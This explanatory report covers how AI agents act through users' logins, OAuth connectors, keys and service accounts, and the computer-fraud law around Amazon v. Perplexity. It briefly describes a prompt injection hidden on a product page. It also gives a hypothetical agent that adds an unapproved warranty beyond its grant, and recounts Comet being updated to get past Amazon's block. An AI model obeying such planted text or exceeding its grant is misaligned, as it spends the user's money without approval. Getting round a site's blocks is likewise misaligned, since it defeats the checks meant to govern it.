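# AI agents acting through human and enterprise credentials

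## What does it mean for an AI agent to act with someone's credentials?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps with software tools to reach a goal someone has given it. Agents read web pages, fill in forms, send email and place orders. To do most of this on a person's behalf, they need a credential, which is anything a computer system accepts as proof of who is acting, such as a password, a secret key, or the cookie a website leaves in a browser after login. An agent with an account's credential can do whatever that account can do. People give agents this access when they turn on an assistant in their own browser, and companies do so when they give an agent an account on their internal systems. Computer-fraud law, contract law, website terms and company security rules all bear on how the agent uses this access, but much of this law and policy took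 shape when the user of a login was a person or a fairly predictable program.

### One refrigerator, ordered twice

The refrigerator in an office kitchen stops cooling, and the office administrator has to replace it. She describes the space and the budget to a chatbot that can only answer in text, and it recommends a model and a shop. She opens the shop's site, where she is still logged in from an earlier order, sees that delivery takes nine days, decides that the office can wait that long, and places the order.

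Now suppose her browser has an agent in it. She tells it the office fridge has died and asks it to order a replacement under $900. The agent searches the same shop, filters by width and price, adds a fridge to the basket, picks a delivery date and presses the same button. The shop charges the card on file. She finds out which model she bought from the confirmation email.

An AI model picked the refrigerator both times. The chatbot's pick was advice that had no effect until the administrator acted on it, whereas the agent made its pick by buying the refrigerator.

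*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, treats a click or a submitted form as a clear grant of intent that an auditor can check later. An instruction to an agent is looser, and the agent has to work out how much authority it conveys. When the administrator asks for "a replacement under $900", the agent has to decide whether the limit includes delivery, whether she wants a warranty, and whether nine days is too long to wait. The shop's records look as though she made those decisions herself. If the agent stops at the checkout page, and she reads the page before clicking the button herself, most of this difference disappears.

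Very little changes for a shop when an AI agent acts through a customer's login. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of the AI company Perplexity, explains how Perplexity's Comet browser works with Amazon's shop. When a customer logs in, Amazon's server creates a cookie, a string of characters associated with that customer, and sends it to the browser. The browser sends the cookie back on later visits, so the server recognises the customer without asking for the password again. Chrome and Firefox work the same way. In Comet, Perplexity's servers help work out which action to take next, but only the browser on the customer's own computer communicates with the shop. The brief is advocacy and relies heavily on that last fact, which also means that the decision and the request come from different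 machines.

The shop might still be able to detect the agent from its behavior. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a decoy website and had seven browsing agents and 56 students carry out three tasks on it, including shopping. Many agents use an ordinary browser with a generic self-description, and some run on the user's own machine and connect from a home network, so neither the self-description nor the network address distinguishes those agents from people. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one of the seven agents, while a classifier that Wang and colleagues trained partly on typing, scrolling and mouse movement caught all seven. Some agents paste text where a person would type it, some delete and retype, and some jump the pointer straight to its target. A shop could use these differences to find today's agents, though the human comparison group came from a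 single university and later agents may well move more like people. Even a perfect detector would not show whether the administrator had sent the software or what she had asked it to do.

In the first version, the administrator could stop the order at any time until she clicked to place it. In the second, she could stop it if she happened to be watching and acted quickly, since the agents in the decoy-site study typically finished a task within three minutes. The shop could refuse agents only to the extent that it recognised them. The company that runs the agent could also stop the order by making the agent pause before every payment, whereas the chatbot's maker in the first version had no part in the purchase. Her employer, which pays for the refrigerator, could prevent the order in either version only if it had already put a limit on the card or the account.

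### What a login proves

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is acting, from authorisation, which decides what that actor may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday. The agent may need no authorisation to search the web for ideas, but it does need authorisation to buy the flight. Similarly, in the two refrigerator orders, the chatbot needed none of the administrator's credentials, but the agent could not have bought anything without one.

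NIST's *Glossary*, part of the US standards agency's digital-identity guidelines, defines authentication as the process by which someone proves possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a hardware key, that belongs to an account. This does not directly prove who is acting. The system infers that from possession, and the inference is sound enough as long as only the account holder uses their passwords and browser.

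After login, a site treats every request from the browser as coming from the account holder for a period called a session. Sessions exist because, as NIST's *Session Management* explains, people who must present their credentials repeatedly find workarounds that are worse for security. The server issues a secret at login, usually in a cookie, and the session then depends on possession of that secret. IETF's *Cookies* (2025), a draft of the internet standard for cookies, says the cookie commonly holds an identifier that the server uses to look up the stored session. The lookup works the same way no matter who sends the identifier. The draft also describes an attack in which a second party holds the same identifier as the user and may thereby gain the user's authority.

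Most systems check the credential but not who or what is using it, because a server sees only the requests it receives, and the secret is the one part of a request that a stranger would find hard to guess. Establishing that a particular person is at the keyboard takes a fresh test of presence, which inconveniences the customer. NIST requires such tests periodically and requires services to end a session after a period of inactivity. But under its rules any activity in the session resets the inactivity clock, including an agent's clicks, so an agent that kept working after an administrator went home could keep her session open until the overall time limit ran out. NIST does address a similar problem with access tokens (strings that let an application act for someone for a limited time). It forbids services from treating a token by itself as a sign that the person is present, because the token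 can outlast the session.

Authorisation checks seldom detect what authentication missed. NIST describes authorisation as a decision to grant access, which systems typically automate by evaluating attributes. For the refrigerator, the shop's software might check that the account has a working card and a delivery address, which are the same whoever places the order. South and colleagues imagine a more worrying case, in which a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with a basic login. Every login check succeeds, and the portal assumes the user has the physician's full capabilities. It opens every patient record, including a specialist's video assessment that the agent cannot use because it handles only text. The agent produces a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks the standard caveat at the end.

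Even before AI agents, a valid session did not prove that the user had decided to take an action. Web engineers have long defended against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a hostile page or link makes a logged-in browser send a command the user never intended. In NIST's example, a bank customer clicks a malicious link in an email and may "unintentionally authorize" a large transfer. That phrase makes sense only because "authorize" has come to mean that the system accepted the command, whatever the customer intended.

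### Impersonation and delegation

One proposed fix is to let the service identify the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one token for another, describes two ways one party can act for another. Under impersonation, the first party receives the second's rights within a defined context and is "indistinguishable" from the second in that context. Under delegation, the first party keeps its own identity, and everyone involved understands that it is acting as a representative.

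Impersonation in this sense need not involve deceit. The administrator switched her agent on and told it what to do, but the agent used her session, so the shop's record shows that she bought a refrigerator. Under delegation, the record would name both of them, the agent as the actor and her as the person it acted for. The distinction is about who is visible in the record, which is easy to confuse with how much power the agent receives. Jones and colleagues point out that a credential for impersonation can be limited to a short time or a single use. A delegated credential could cover nearly everything in the account.

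South observes that services now often cannot tell agents' actions from their users', and recommends replacing impersonation with delegation, partly because mixing the two weakens accountability. With delegation, the shop could set different rules for agents, such as letting them browse and fill baskets but asking for a person at the checkout. It still could not know whether this was the refrigerator the administrator wanted. *AI Identity* (2026) treats a valid credential as necessary but insufficient, since it cannot prove that the agent is carrying out the intent of the person it represents. The clearest example is prompt injection, in which text placed in what an agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. If a seller hid a line on a product page that steered agents towards the most expensive model, an agent that obeyed it would still hold a valid credential, and under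 delegation the record would still name the administrator correctly.

### Whose approval?

The question of whether the agent was authorised to buy the refrigerator has at least four answers, because the account holder, the site's owner, the employer and the law each have some standing to allow or forbid the purchase. A formal approval is a decision to allow an action, made by whichever of them has that standing.

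The administrator, as account holder, can authorize the agent through a grant or an approval. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on limiting what agents can do, distinguishes the two. A grant gives the agent part of her authority under stated conditions. An approval is her explicit confirmation of a particular sensitive step, or of a step beyond the grant. When she asked for the purchase, she granted the agent authority to buy a replacement for under $900. If the agent chooses a refrigerator at $870 and accepts a $110 warranty that the shop offers before checkout, the $980 total exceeds the grant, and she has not approved the excess. This is so even if her employer would have paid it. As Zhou and Zhang note, completing the task does not establish that the agent stayed within its authority.

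Even if the agent follows the user's instruction exactly, the shop's terms of service may prohibit automated purchases. The agent then has the user's approval but not the shop's, and the shop may never notice that the purchase was automated.

Or the shop may allow agents, but the company she works for requires a manager's signature on anything over $500. If the agent makes such a purchase without one, she and the shop have approved it but her employer has not. The same would be true if she had placed the order herself, but she might have remembered the rule when she saw the total. The agent would have that information only if someone had put it in the instructions.

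Unlike the other approvals, the law's comes from rules that exist before the purchase, so there is nobody to ask. These rules apply whether or not anyone thinks of them. Suppose the agent buys the refrigerator on instalments, and a statute requires the borrower's own signature on a credit agreement. That signature would still be missing even if the administrator, the shop and the employer were all content. The law can also allow what a site owner forbids. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no authorisation to interact with the shop. A federal appeals court nonetheless held that Amazon's computer-fraud claims were unlikely to succeed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

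These approvals partly depend on one another. The legal answer in particular often depends on whether somebody else gave permission, and much litigation concerns whose permission should count. But none of the approvals follows automatically from another. Zhou and Zhang reach the same conclusion about the technical steps inside an agent's work, where permission to read a document, for example, need not include permission to send it to anyone. The session cookie was valid in every variation on the refrigerator order.

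### The question, and two simple answers

So when someone hands an agent a credential, does advice turn into action without anyone having formally approved the action?

Two proposals come close to treating a valid login as enough approval for an agent to do whatever the account may do, but both set conditions that a login check cannot test. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that anyone entitled to use a service should be able to delegate that use to an agent, with a strong presumption against blocking it, because the agent is a tool the user has chosen, like a browser. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would make this delegation a right that account holders could revoke and that adds nothing to what the account could already do. The first proposal requires the agent to be authenticated and to stay within the scope its user set. An agent that adds an unwanted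 warranty to a refrigerator purchase exceeds that scope while passing every check the shop makes.

The other simple answer is that an action is approved only when the account holder, the site owner and the employer have each explicitly agreed to it and the law clearly allows it. This test recognises that one may approve what another does not, but the purchase the administrator made by hand fails it too. The shop had accepted customers in general, her employer had perhaps never considered refrigerators, and nobody consulted a lawyer. People routinely buy things on standing permission and silence. Asking for explicit approval every time might not produce real decisions either, since South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply and warns that they will start to approve by reflex. Requiring the site owner's approval is also contentious because it gives the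 site a say over which software its customers use, and EFF objects to companies holding that kind of veto over how the public reaches their public pages.

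## How does an agent obtain the power to act in an account?

The office administrator's agent could buy a refrigerator because it worked inside her browser, where she was already logged in to the shop. Agents also get into accounts through a browser on a rented computer, through a connector the user authorises, with a key somebody has copied into a file, or with an account of their own. These five routes differ a good deal in who lets the agent in and what that person agrees to.

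### The user's own browser

The administrator installs a browser with a built-in agent, or adds an agent to Chrome as an extension, and turns it on. She does nothing at the shop. The agent gets its power from a secret that was already in her browser, the session cookie. In Comet, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief (2026), her password also stays on her device, while Perplexity's servers may receive her instructions, information about the page on screen and relevant browsing history.

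Since nobody issues a new credential, the shop gets no chance to set terms for the agent, and most of the limits come from the agent's maker. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three settings for its browser agent, Claude. The user can approve each action herself, let Claude check its own actions for safety and ask only when necessary, or turn off both the questions and the checks. The second setting is the default in the newer version of the extension's panel. Under every setting, Anthropic bars Claude from making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files, so an administrator with this extension would have to place the refrigerator order herself, though another company's agent might place it for her using the same cookie.

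A user can also keep the agent out of her logged-in sessions. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode in the Atlas browser, in which the agent ignores existing cookies and enters her accounts only with her specific approval.

The shop can't see these settings, and its log records the administrator's account. The extension keeps the history of the permissions she gave Claude, and she can withdraw permission for a single site there. Logging out of the shop instead would end the session for both Claude and her.

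### A browser on a rented computer

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a remote computer and has none of the user's cookies, saved passwords or open tabs. Notebookcheck reports that the agent previously would not log in to any site. Now the agent pauses when it reaches a login page, and a separate AI model checks the page for signs of phishing. The user types a username, password and any two-factor code into a form that sends them straight to the remote browser. The model doing the task never receives the username or password, and OpenAI does not store them.

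The site issues a session cookie, as it would for any other login, and the cookie stays in the remote browser. Later tasks can use the session until it expires or the user clears it, and a task can continue after she shuts her laptop. If the administrator logs in on Monday so that the agent can track her delivery, the agent may still be able to order a second refrigerator on Thursday.

By default, OpenAI's agent asks the user before it visits a new site, and OpenAI has designed it to ask again before payments, bookings and other steps that are hard to reverse. Permission to visit the shop does not count as confirmation of a purchase. But on Thursday the shop would no longer be a new site, so only the purchase confirmation would remain.

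A site can learn more about this kind of agent than about one in the customer's own browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the cloud browser signs each request cryptographically, so that the site can check that it came from ChatGPT. Willison, a software developer, examined requests from an earlier ChatGPT agent in August 2025 and found the browser listed as Chrome and, on a separate line, ChatGPT listed as the signer. The shop's order history may still show only the customer, unless the shop stores the signature with the order. The customer can withdraw access by clearing the site's data in ChatGPT's settings, which signs out the remote browser but leaves her own browser logged in.

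### A connector authorised through OAuth

OAuth is a family of standards that lets someone give an application limited access to an account at another service without sharing the password. South and colleagues give the example of an online calendar that reads its user's itinerary from an airline. AI products use OAuth for connectors, which link an agent to a service's API (the set of commands the service offers to other software) so that the agent does not have to click through web pages.

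Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. South recalls that its original design included no authentication. The protocol has since spread widely. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that its development kits have over 400 million monthly downloads and that Claude's directory lists over 950 MCP servers, the programs through which services offer their tools to agents.

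Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how an application obtains access. Suppose the administrator wants her agent to add the refrigerator delivery to the office calendar.

1. The agent's application contacts the calendar's MCP server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply points to the system that issues tokens. The reply should also give the scope that the request needs, which is the list of operations the token must permit.
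2. The application makes up a random secret and keeps it. It then opens the issuer's page in the administrator's browser and attaches a scrambled version of the secret. She logs in on that page, so the application never handles her password.
3. A consent screen names the application and what it wants to do, in this case read and add calendar events. She clicks to allow it.
4. The issuer sends her browser back to the application with an authorisation code. The application exchanges this code for an access token, and has to supply the original secret to do so. A thief who had intercepted the code would not have the secret.
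5. The application attaches the token to every call it makes. The server checks that the token is still valid, that the issuer made it for this particular server, and that it covers the operation. The delivery then appears in the calendar.
6. After the token expires, the server refuses further calls. The application may also have received a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without showing her the consent screen again.

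If the agent later tries to delete an event, the server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope. The application can then ask the administrator for that scope.

The consent screen lets the account holder decide on the agent's powers before it has any, and the issuer can record her answer. But she approves a kind of operation rather than a particular task. Permission to add events covers both the refrigerator delivery and a 6 a.m. meeting for the entire company. (A later section discusses whether a permission can follow the task more closely.) The scope may also be wider than the agent needs. Under the protocol, applications should ask for as little as possible, but if a server refuses a request without naming a scope, the application requests everything on the server's published list.

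Another gap arises when the MCP server has to log in to a second system to do the work, because the administrator's token is valid only for the MCP server itself. South notes that developers often improvise this second login, so a request made with a narrow token may be carried out with a much broader credential.

Companies can now skip the individual consent screen. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes how an IT department can authorise a connector once, through the identity provider that manages its employees' logins. The employer approves the access without asking each employee, and employees find the connector ready when they first log in. An engineer at one customer, a company of 2,000 people, says this replaced a queue of approvals for each new hire. Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* adds that employees can still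 connect personal services.

The same identity provider can withdraw access when someone leaves the company. This works best if tokens expire quickly, because a service may keep accepting a token it has already issued. Outside a company, users disconnect the application themselves.

### What an auditor can learn from a token

Two invented tokens for the calendar, simplified to make them readable, show the difference between impersonation and delegation.

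```
Plain user token                  Delegated token

{                                 {
  "sub": "administrator-4417",      "sub": "administrator-4417",
  "aud": "office-calendar",         "act": {"sub": "agent-09"},
  "scope": "events.add",            "aud": "office-calendar",
  "exp": "7 Dec 2026, 15:00"        "scope": "events.add",
}                                   "exp": "7 Dec 2026, 15:00"
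                                  }
```

The token's "sub" (subject) field identifies the person whose authority it conveys, and its "act" (actor) field identifies the agent using that authority. The "aud" (audience) field identifies the server that should accept the token, and the "exp" (expiration) field gives the time when it expires.

Suppose forty copies of the refrigerator delivery appear in the office calendar. An auditor could learn from the plain token that the entries came from the administrator's account and that the account had permission to add them, but not whether the administrator added them herself or her agent got stuck in a loop. The delegated token would show that agent-09 made the entries. The auditor could then look up what else that agent had done for the administrator, and the company could block the agent without removing the administrator's access.

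Neither token contains her instruction, so the auditor still could not tell whether she had asked for one entry or forty. The extra field is also useless if the calendar does not log it. Many real tokens contain a client ID, a label for the application that requested the token. South considers this too uninformative because it does not distinguish an agent from other software.

### A key in a file

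An API key is a long-lived secret that lets software call a service directly. A personal access token is similar but tied to one person's account. Someone creates the key on the service's settings page and copies it into a configuration file or an environment variable, which is a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. An agent running on that machine can then use the key.

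Under the Model Context Protocol, developers should skip the OAuth procedure and take credentials from the environment when an MCP server runs on the user's own computer and exchanges text directly with the agent's application. This makes it much easier for a programmer to have an agent query a test database on her laptop, but it also means that no consent screen names the agent. The credential may be a key she created two years earlier for a backup script, and the service will accept it from the agent too.

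When an agent uses an API key, the service attributes its actions to the key's owner, which may be a person, a project or a whole company. The key's permissions depend on what the service let the owner choose when creating it. If several programs share a key, the log doesn't show which of them made a request, and deleting the key to stop the agent also stops the other programs, such as a backup script.

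Keys remain in use partly because services offer nothing better. Bil Harmer, the security chief of the database company Supabase, says in Anthropic's announcement that customers who wanted to use Supabase through Claude previously had to be an organisation's owner or give personal access tokens to everyone on the team. South suggests that companies put a gateway in front of older systems, which checks a detailed agent token and exchanges it for the plain key the old system accepts. The company can then tell which agent acted if it keeps the gateway's log, but the old system still receives only the key.

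### An account of the agent's own

A service account belongs to software rather than a person. If the company wants an agent to match invoices with deliveries every night, when the administrator is at home, the IT department creates an account for the agent and gives that account a role in the accounting system, so no employee has to lend the agent a login.

The secret may be an ordinary key. A company can also use SPIFFE, a standard under which its own infrastructure checks what a piece of software is and issues it a short-lived identity document. The infrastructure replaces the document automatically, so there is no permanent key to leak. As South points out, SPIFFE depends on the company controlling the machines, and another company cannot check what is running on them.

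An agent with its own account appears in the log under its own name, but the log may omit whoever asked it to act. If an employee without access to salaries requests them through an agent whose account has access, the payroll system treats the request as valid. South therefore recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will receive its output. There may also be nobody to consult when the agent reaches the limit of its permissions. Under the Model Context Protocol, an application acting for a user is expected to request additional scope, but one acting on its own behalf may give up.

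When an agent has its own account, IT can stop the agent by disabling that account without locking anyone else out. Keeping track of many such accounts is harder, and the later discussion of how companies manage agents covers it.

| | Own browser | Cloud browser | OAuth connector | API key or personal access token | Service account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What someone does** | Turns the agent on in a logged-in browser | Logs in through a form | Accepts a consent screen, or IT authorises it for everyone | Creates a key and copies it to the agent's machine | IT creates the account and gives it a role |
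| **Secret and its place** | Session cookie on the user's device | Session cookie on a remote computer | Access token, sometimes a refresh token, with the agent's application | Long-lived key in a file or environment variable | Key or short-lived identity document with the agent's software |
| **What the service sees** | The customer | The customer, plus the provider's signature if there is one | The user and usually the application | The key's owner | The agent's account |
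| **Limits** | The agent maker's settings | The maker's settings, and any block by the site | Scope, expiry and the intended server | Whatever the service lets the key's owner set | The account's role |
| **What the log records** | The customer | The customer, and the agent if the site keeps the signature | The user, and the agent if the token and log include it | The key's owner | The agent, often without the person who asked |
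| **How to withdraw access** | Remove the site's permission or turn the agent off | Clear the site's data | Disconnect the application, or remove access at the identity provider | Delete the key | Disable the account |

### Two designs for naming both parties

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al.) proposes a set of tokens that would let a service check the person, the agent and the link between them. The administrator first logs in to an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that confirms people's identities to other sites, and registers her agent there. The provider issues the same ID token about her that it already uses for everyday logins. The agent also gets a token, with an identifier and, if its maker chooses, a description of what it can and cannot do.

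She then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two tokens, for instance by including a digital fingerprint of each, and sets out what the agent may do. It should also specify when the permission ends or where a service can check whether she has withdrawn it. A shop that trusts the provider can verify everything before it lets the agent in. In the telemedicine case from the same paper, the portal would have detected that the physician's agent could handle only text, and could have asked for a human to review the video.

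South and colleagues want the signature to ensure that the user knowingly granted the listed powers. It can prove that she signed, but she may not have read the list. They also acknowledge several practical drawbacks. A user might have to log in separately to every service the agent needs, as people do when they set up a new email program. The OpenID provider could track the agent from site to site and build a profile of its user. Verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that an agent can show directly to a service, would reduce that tracking, but developers would have to rebuild tested OpenID features such as renewal and withdrawal. Some limits also work only if the service the agent is using enforces them.

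The OpenID Foundation paper that South edited in October 2025 relies more on what already exists. It recommends an "on-behalf-of" procedure that produces a token like the delegated one above. South thinks today's OAuth works well when the user is present and one company controls the agent, the logins and the tools. Most of the paper is about cases that don't meet those conditions.

Permissions are harder to control when an agent hands work to other agents. The refrigerator agent might ask a courier's agent to book a delivery slot, and that agent might ask a third to check traffic. A server at the end of the chain needs to verify every link back to the administrator, and each handover should narrow the permission. A central server can issue a narrower token each time, which makes permission easier to withdraw but delays every handover. With formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, an agent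 can restrict its own token and pass it on without contacting anyone, but the administrator then has no clear way to revoke the copies promptly if she changes her mind. South suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, which limits the damage if it is withdrawn late.

The user may also be away when the agent needs an answer. An OpenID standard, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, lets the agent send a request to the user's phone and continue with other work while it waits. No popular protocol yet handles an agent that serves several people at once, such as one in a team's chat channel, where each member may have different permissions. A token with a single "sub" field is poorly suited to that case.

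### What products and standards use in late 2026

OAuth connectors have become ordinary. WorkOS, which sells login software, says the system that lets IT departments authorise them centrally is now a stable extension to the Model Context Protocol. During single sign-on, the identity provider gives the application a signed statement about the employee, and the application exchanges it for an access token at each service. WorkOS says Microsoft's code editor VS Code added support in version 1.123 in June 2026. Okta, the first identity provider to work with Claude's version of the system, says the protocol's official TypeScript and Java development kits support the extension and Python support is on the way.

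Standards for naming the agent in the token have developed more slowly. Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025) proposed in *OAuth 2.0 Extension* that an application should name the agent when it asks for the user's consent, and that the agent should prove its own identity when the application exchanges the code for a token. The user would then know which agent she was approving. The proposal was an Internet draft, which lapses after six months unless someone renews it, and it expired in February 2026. Two months later, McGuinness (2026) wrote in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that the "act" field existed but the specifications lacked a consistent way to use it across different kinds of token. A service that receives agents from several companies therefore cannot rely on each token containing the same information.

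Vendors have built their own systems for giving agents separate identities inside a company. South lists Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and a product from Okta among them, and warns that these systems work together only to a limited extent.

### Why browser agents still mostly impersonate

OAuth works only where a service has built an interface to connect to. OpenAI advises users to prefer a connected app when one can do the task, but a directory of 950 servers covers a tiny part of the web. A browser agent can try any site that a person can use. Most shops have a login page but no consent screen where a customer could let an agent fill a basket without letting it pay. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, report from an earlier case study that shopping sites have no standard way to delegate a purchase. The agent uses the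 customer's session because the site offers no other kind of access.

OpenAI's cloud browser signs its requests using Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard set out in the September draft of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). An agent's operator publishes a key at a web address and signs requests with it, so that a site can recognise the same agent from one visit to the next. Akamai, Cloudflare and other companies that filter web traffic can check OpenAI's signatures for their customers. But the draft explicitly leaves out authentication of human users and does not define delegation. If a signed request arrives with the administrator's cookie, the shop can reasonably guess that she sent the agent, but it has no statement from her confirming this.

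Signing is also voluntary, and it can make an agent easier to block. OpenAI warns that a site may block its cloud browser even when the same page works in the user's own browser. An unsigned agent on the user's laptop looks much more like an ordinary customer, so a developer that wants its agent to finish the task has some reason not to sign its requests.

Kim and Kim built a prototype shop to show what real delegation would require. A customer chooses how far to trust an agent, and a separate authorisation server creates a temporary key for it. When the agent tries to log in, the shop displays a random 32-digit number, and the agent proves it has the key by using it to compute a response from the number. In their example, a high-trust agent must log in again after two hours, and a low-trust one after five minutes. The shop limits each agent to the data the customer has allowed it to reach.

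This gives the agent an identity separate from the customer's, but the shop has to build a second login and rely on an outside server to run it. Comet worked without Amazon's cooperation because it could use a customer's ordinary session. Computer-fraud law determines whether Comet needed Amazon's permission.

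## Is it computer fraud when an agent logs in as its user?

In the United States, it is probably not computer fraud for an agent to use its user's account if the agent works inside the user's own browser and the user did the logging in. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, reached that conclusion in August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the first appeals ruling on AI agents under the main computer-fraud statute. Ten years earlier, the same court had held a company liable for using Facebook accounts with the owners' permission. The court reconciled the two results by asking whose computer contacts the website, so the answer is much less certain for agents that run anywhere else.

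### What a site owner has to prove

Congress enacted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986 as a criminal law, but people who suffer losses can also sue under it. On Cooley's summary, a site owner relying on the part of the statute that Amazon used must show that the defendant:

1. intentionally accessed a computer
2. without authorisation, or in excess of the access it was allowed
3. and thereby obtained information
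4. from a protected computer
5. causing at least $5,000 of loss within one year.

An online shop can easily show that its server is a protected computer, since the term covers any computer used in interstate commerce, and that a visitor obtained information from it. Loss is harder to show. If an office administrator's agent orders a refrigerator and she pays for it, the shop has made a sale. Loss under the statute is mostly the cost of responding, such as staff hours spent finding out what happened and repairing any damage. A single order would rarely reach the $5,000 threshold, but a long effort to detect and block an agent can. Amazon met the threshold in the district court, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). A prosecutor bringing the basic criminal charge does not have to prove any loss.

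The statute does not define the two remaining terms, "accessed" and "authorisation". Until recently, most litigation over shared logins concerned authorisation, because it seemed obvious who had accessed the computer.

### Borrowed logins before AI agents

David Nosal left the executive-search firm Korn/Ferry to set up a competitor, and some colleagues followed him. After the firm revoked their access to its database of candidates, they got back in using the password of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked there and had agreed to share it. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), known as *Nosal II*, the Ninth Circuit upheld Nosal's conviction. The court held that the assistant's consent made no difference because she had no authority to give access to people whose access her employer had revoked. Judge Reinhardt, in dissent, saw no workable line between this and the password sharing of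 millions of ordinary people. The majority thought the case bore little resemblance to asking a spouse to log in to an email account and print a boarding pass.

People now ask AI agents to do errands like printing a boarding pass, but the agent usually comes from a company. A week later, the same court decided a case about a company, Power Ventures, whose website gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a 2008 promotion, Power's users clicked a button that let it create events and messages on Facebook inviting their friends to join. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its network address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

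In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the court accepted that Power could at first have reasonably relied on its users' permission, but after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, Power needed Facebook's permission too. The court compared this to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can eject the visitor, and the friend's permission doesn't entitle the visitor to come back. The court added that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

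Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in computer crime, had proposed a different test for shared passwords in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), an article in the *Columbia Law Review*. He argued that someone using another person's login should count as authorised while acting as that person's agent, in the legal sense of acting on their behalf, but not when using the account for their own purposes. The spouse printing a boarding pass meets this test. Nosal's associates fail it because they were searching the database for their new business, not on the assistant's behalf.

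Under Kerr's test, a court would look at what the company behind an AI agent does inside the account. A company whose agent finds a refrigerator under $900 and orders it is acting for the administrator. If the company also copied her order history to build advertising profiles, it would be doing that for itself. The test depends far more on the account holder's instructions than on the shop's preferences, so it would have favoured Power more than the Ninth Circuit's approach did. The court did not adopt the test in either of the 2016 cases.

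The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia took money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Ropes & Gray explain that a person exceeds authorised access by entering off-limits parts of a computer, such as restricted files or databases, and not by misusing information they were entitled to see. The majority described access as a gate that is either up or down for a given person, but left open whether only a technical barrier can close it or whether a contract or workplace policy can too. An agent that breaks a shop's rules inside an account its user may enter seems closer to the sergeant's misuse of permitted access than to unauthorised entry.

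In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public LinkedIn profiles, which anyone can view without logging in, was not access without authorisation. That ruling helps an agent that compares refrigerator prices on public pages, although hiQ later lost to LinkedIn on contract grounds and accepted $500,000 in damages against it in a settlement recorded by the court. The ruling is of little help to an agent at the checkout, because saved addresses, past orders and payment cards are behind a password.

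The last case before Comet was *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022). BrandTotal, an advertising-research company, had volunteers install a browser extension called UpVoice, which collected data about the advertisements on their social-media pages. A federal district court found that the 2021 version accessed only data that Meta had already sent to the volunteers' computers and did not communicate with Meta's servers. The court had moved from asking who gave permission to asking who made the request, and a court later decided Amazon's case on that second question.

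### How Comet worked, and why Amazon objected

Comet's agent is an optional feature that Perplexity calls the Assistant. *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reproduces the Ninth Circuit's description of how it works. When a customer asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The court found that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs both the user's direction and those instructions. Only the browser requests pages from Amazon.

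The judges took the clearest version of this account from EFF's brief and found it consistent with what both companies had told them. Amazon's own expert had conceded that Perplexity's machines sent no direct requests to Amazon, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, a report on Perplexity's appeal brief. Perplexity also said in the brief that the Assistant could not log in to an Amazon account by itself. The customer logged in the usual way and also had to authorise any purchase manually. Strictly speaking, then, Comet worked in a session that its user had opened, and never logged in as the user.

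Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not be welcome in its store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* recounts what Amazon's complaint alleges happened next. Amazon repeated its objection in August 2025 and put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon then contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September.

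In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of putting customers' data at risk, because Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. Amazon also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for instance because customers could not add a product to a delivery already on its way. But the core of the dispute, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), was the user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have shown Amazon when the Assistant was active. Amazon had made clear that it would use such a string to block the Assistant, so Perplexity had an obvious reason to refuse.

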